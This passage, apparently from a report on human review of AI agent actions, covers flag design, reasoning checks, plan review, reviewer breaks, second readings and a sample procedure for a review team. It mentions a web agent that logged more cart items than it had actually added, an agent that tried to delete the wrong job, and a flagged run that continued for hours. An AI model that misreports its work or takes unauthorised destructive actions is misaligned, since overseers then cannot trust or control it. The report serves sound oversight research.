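The generic "malware.binary" alert at Target would have lacked most of these five qualities. The track record and the colleagues' notes could anchor a reviewer, so the reviewer can see them only after making a provisional judgement. The five qualities come from what analysts said they wanted, and nobody seems to have tested whether flags that have all five lead to better decisions.

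Researchers have tested some display changes with people who check AI agents. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, fuller information reduced the share of unsafe requests that volunteers approved. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had less success with a web-browsing agent (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In their first study, one participant asked the agent to order a pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, although the cart contained two. A flag should therefore show the state of the system wherever it can, rather than the agent's account of it.

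Their second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had interpreted them. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The third study tested a new display based on these findings. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so the third could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still a concern, because a clear display can make weak evidence look complete.

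Software can also gather the evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that links an agent's important decisions to the original messages, commands and code. It uses fixed rules, not a language model's summary, so the reviewer can trace each link to its source. The tool helped most of the eight AI models they tested to identify decisions that a user should verify and to find the evidence for them. They did not measure whether it helps human reviewers.

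### A reason, or a check with an answer

Requiring reviewers to give a reason before each approval should make it harder to approve without reading. It also exposes lucky guesses, like those of the SOC analysts who closed alarms correctly but mostly couldn't explain them. For high-stakes decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

Reviewers who must write a reason for each decision may just paste "looks fine" every time. Some may also decide first and then invent a reason, which could make them more attached to a mistake. A specific question is better because its answer can be wrong. For example, before approving a deletion, the reviewer might have to enter how many files will be deleted and where the backup is. Someone who hasn't looked won't know, and a colleague can check the answer later.

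The generic checks that Dissanayake and colleagues observed indirectly support this. In interviews before their experiment, one person said that a long exchange with an AI could still be mindless if the user only kept typing replies such as "yes" or "no". Neither finding proves that a compulsory check would work. Such a check takes time and can narrow reviewers' attention to the one item on the form, so the company should reserve it for actions with large possible losses and change the question when the risks change.

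### Whole plans instead of single steps

Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of small approvals with one larger decision, which should reduce approval fatigue. It is also suited to catching harm that only shows across several steps, as with the invoice data in Hossain and colleagues' scenario. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but Anthropic has not shown that they catch more harm by reviewing plans.

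A reviewer who sees only an agent's plan cannot catch mistakes in how the agent carries it out. For example, a plan to "remove outdated files" may be what the user wants, but the command that carries it out may delete the wrong directory. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. The reviewer therefore needs to check again just before the work becomes hard to undo, with all the changes shown together and any departures from the plan marked. If every step can be reversed, this second check can wait until the end.

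Deciding even further in advance can backfire. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Most of the rules they set were to be asked each time. The groups also differed in other ways, so the rules may not fully explain the result.

### Breaks, rotation and practice

European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on aviation security research, points out that this is harder to organise when screeners work in a separate room, because they can't move to another position at the checkpoint. Reviewers of AI agents have the same problem, because they also have no other position to move to.

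The 20-minute figure is a poor guide to how long reviewers should work, because they read at their own pace. The number of decisions they make may matter more than the time they spend. In Anthropic's test, people who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked far fewer dangerous commands, though nobody has tested whether a break would have helped them. A company could start with a limit of an hour or less, compare reviewers' accuracy on seeded cases at the beginning and end of sessions, and adjust the limit. Very short sessions can waste work, since a reviewer interrupted halfway through a long record has to start again.

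Rotation can also maintain reviewers' skills if they spend part of their time working without the monitor. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort may explain some of the fall. American nuclear regulators already require practice. Reactor operators have to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest a similar scheme for people who check AI's work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking and a regular unaided test.

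### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful actions, make their mistakes independently, and can each block an action alone, together they catch 96%. If each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless actions, together they wrongly block 19%. Real pairs will catch less than 96% of harmful actions because, like a monitor and a reviewer, they will tend to miss the same difficult cases. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which adding a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

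Even if the two readings' errors are independent, a second reading catches much less harm than a first. Rereading 100 harmful actions catches 16 more of them, while reading 100 unread harmful actions would catch 80. A team that can't finish its queue should therefore read a flag twice only if the flag's expected loss per minute of reading is more than five times that of the next unread flag.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, which could anchor them as a monitor's score does. Both reviewers may also relax because somebody else is checking. The team can use seeded cases to test for this, by comparing the hit rate on flags that reviewers know will get a second reading with the rate on the rest.

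### A reviewer with nothing to gain

A user who wants a task finished has a reason to approve an agent's actions, as does a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers choose reviewers who do not benefit from approval and drop output targets that discourage careful review. Reviewer independence is a standard principle in auditing, but no trial seems to have measured how much harm it prevents with AI agents.

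The main drawback of an independent reviewer is that they don't know what the user meant. A good compromise is for the reviewer to ask the user a factual question, such as "Did you mean the branches on the server?", but still make the decision themselves. An independent reviewer can also become too cautious if the company blames them for every problem they miss but never for a needless delay.

### Do training and warnings help?

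General warnings about bias have not worked well. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also show automation bias and that training and instructions had not prevented it. The results from Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers and Bono's analysts fit that finding. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who was knowingly approving work without checking it and who said, "It is more of a discipline problem."

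Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to reduce the prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at and splitting each display into two halves. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

Teaching reviewers to recognise particular failures is more promising. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed, although they may have improved through practice alone. A training session on the company's last ten incidents is probably more useful than one on the psychology of bias.

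### A procedure for a team of three

Suppose three people review flags that a company's monitor has already ranked by expected loss per minute. None of them works on the projects they review. A review takes eight minutes on average, and each person does four sessions a day of five reviews each, with at least ten minutes of other work between sessions. The team therefore completes 60 reviews a day, and each person spends two hours and 40 minutes reviewing.

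| Use of the day's 60 reviews | Number |
|---|---|
| First readings of real flags, in ranked order or from a small random sample | 48 |
| Seeded harmful cases | 3 |
| Seeded harmless cases | 3 |
| Second readings | 6 |

One of the flags comes from the earlier case in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The software holds the action and shows the reviewer the user's exact words, the job's name, how long it has been running and whether anyone could restart it. It keeps the monitor's score hidden. To fill in the job's owner on the form, the reviewer follows the link to the cluster's own records, finds that the job belongs to somebody else, and enters "harmful" as a provisional judgement.

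The reviewer now sees the score, which is only 12%, with the comment "routine job management". The reviewer can change the judgement but has to say which piece of evidence justified the change. In this case the reviewer keeps the original judgement, blocks the deletion and asks the user which job they meant.

If the reviewer had approved the action or answered "can't tell", the flag might have gone to a colleague for a second reading. The six second readings go to the approvals and uncertain cases with the highest expected losses, because a second reader can't catch anything more in an action the first has already blocked. The colleague sees the same evidence but not the first judgement. If the work is already running, the reviewer can pause it before finishing the review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person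 began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Reviewers are told whether they were right immediately after each seeded case. A colleague from outside the team prepares the cases from past incidents and varies the type of harm. At 8.3% precision, about four of the day's 48 real flags are harmful, so the three seeded ones raise the harmful share of first readings from 8% to 13%. After four weeks the team has judged 60 seeded harmful cases. If it caught 48, its hit rate is between about 68% and 88%. Each person has judged only 20, and the true hit rate of someone who caught 16 could be from 58% to 92%. The manager therefore waits three months before comparing individuals.

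The seeded cases and second readings take a fifth of the team's time. On days when the monitor raises more than 48 flags, the reviewers leave the lowest-ranked ones unread and record how many they left, instead of speeding up to clear the queue.
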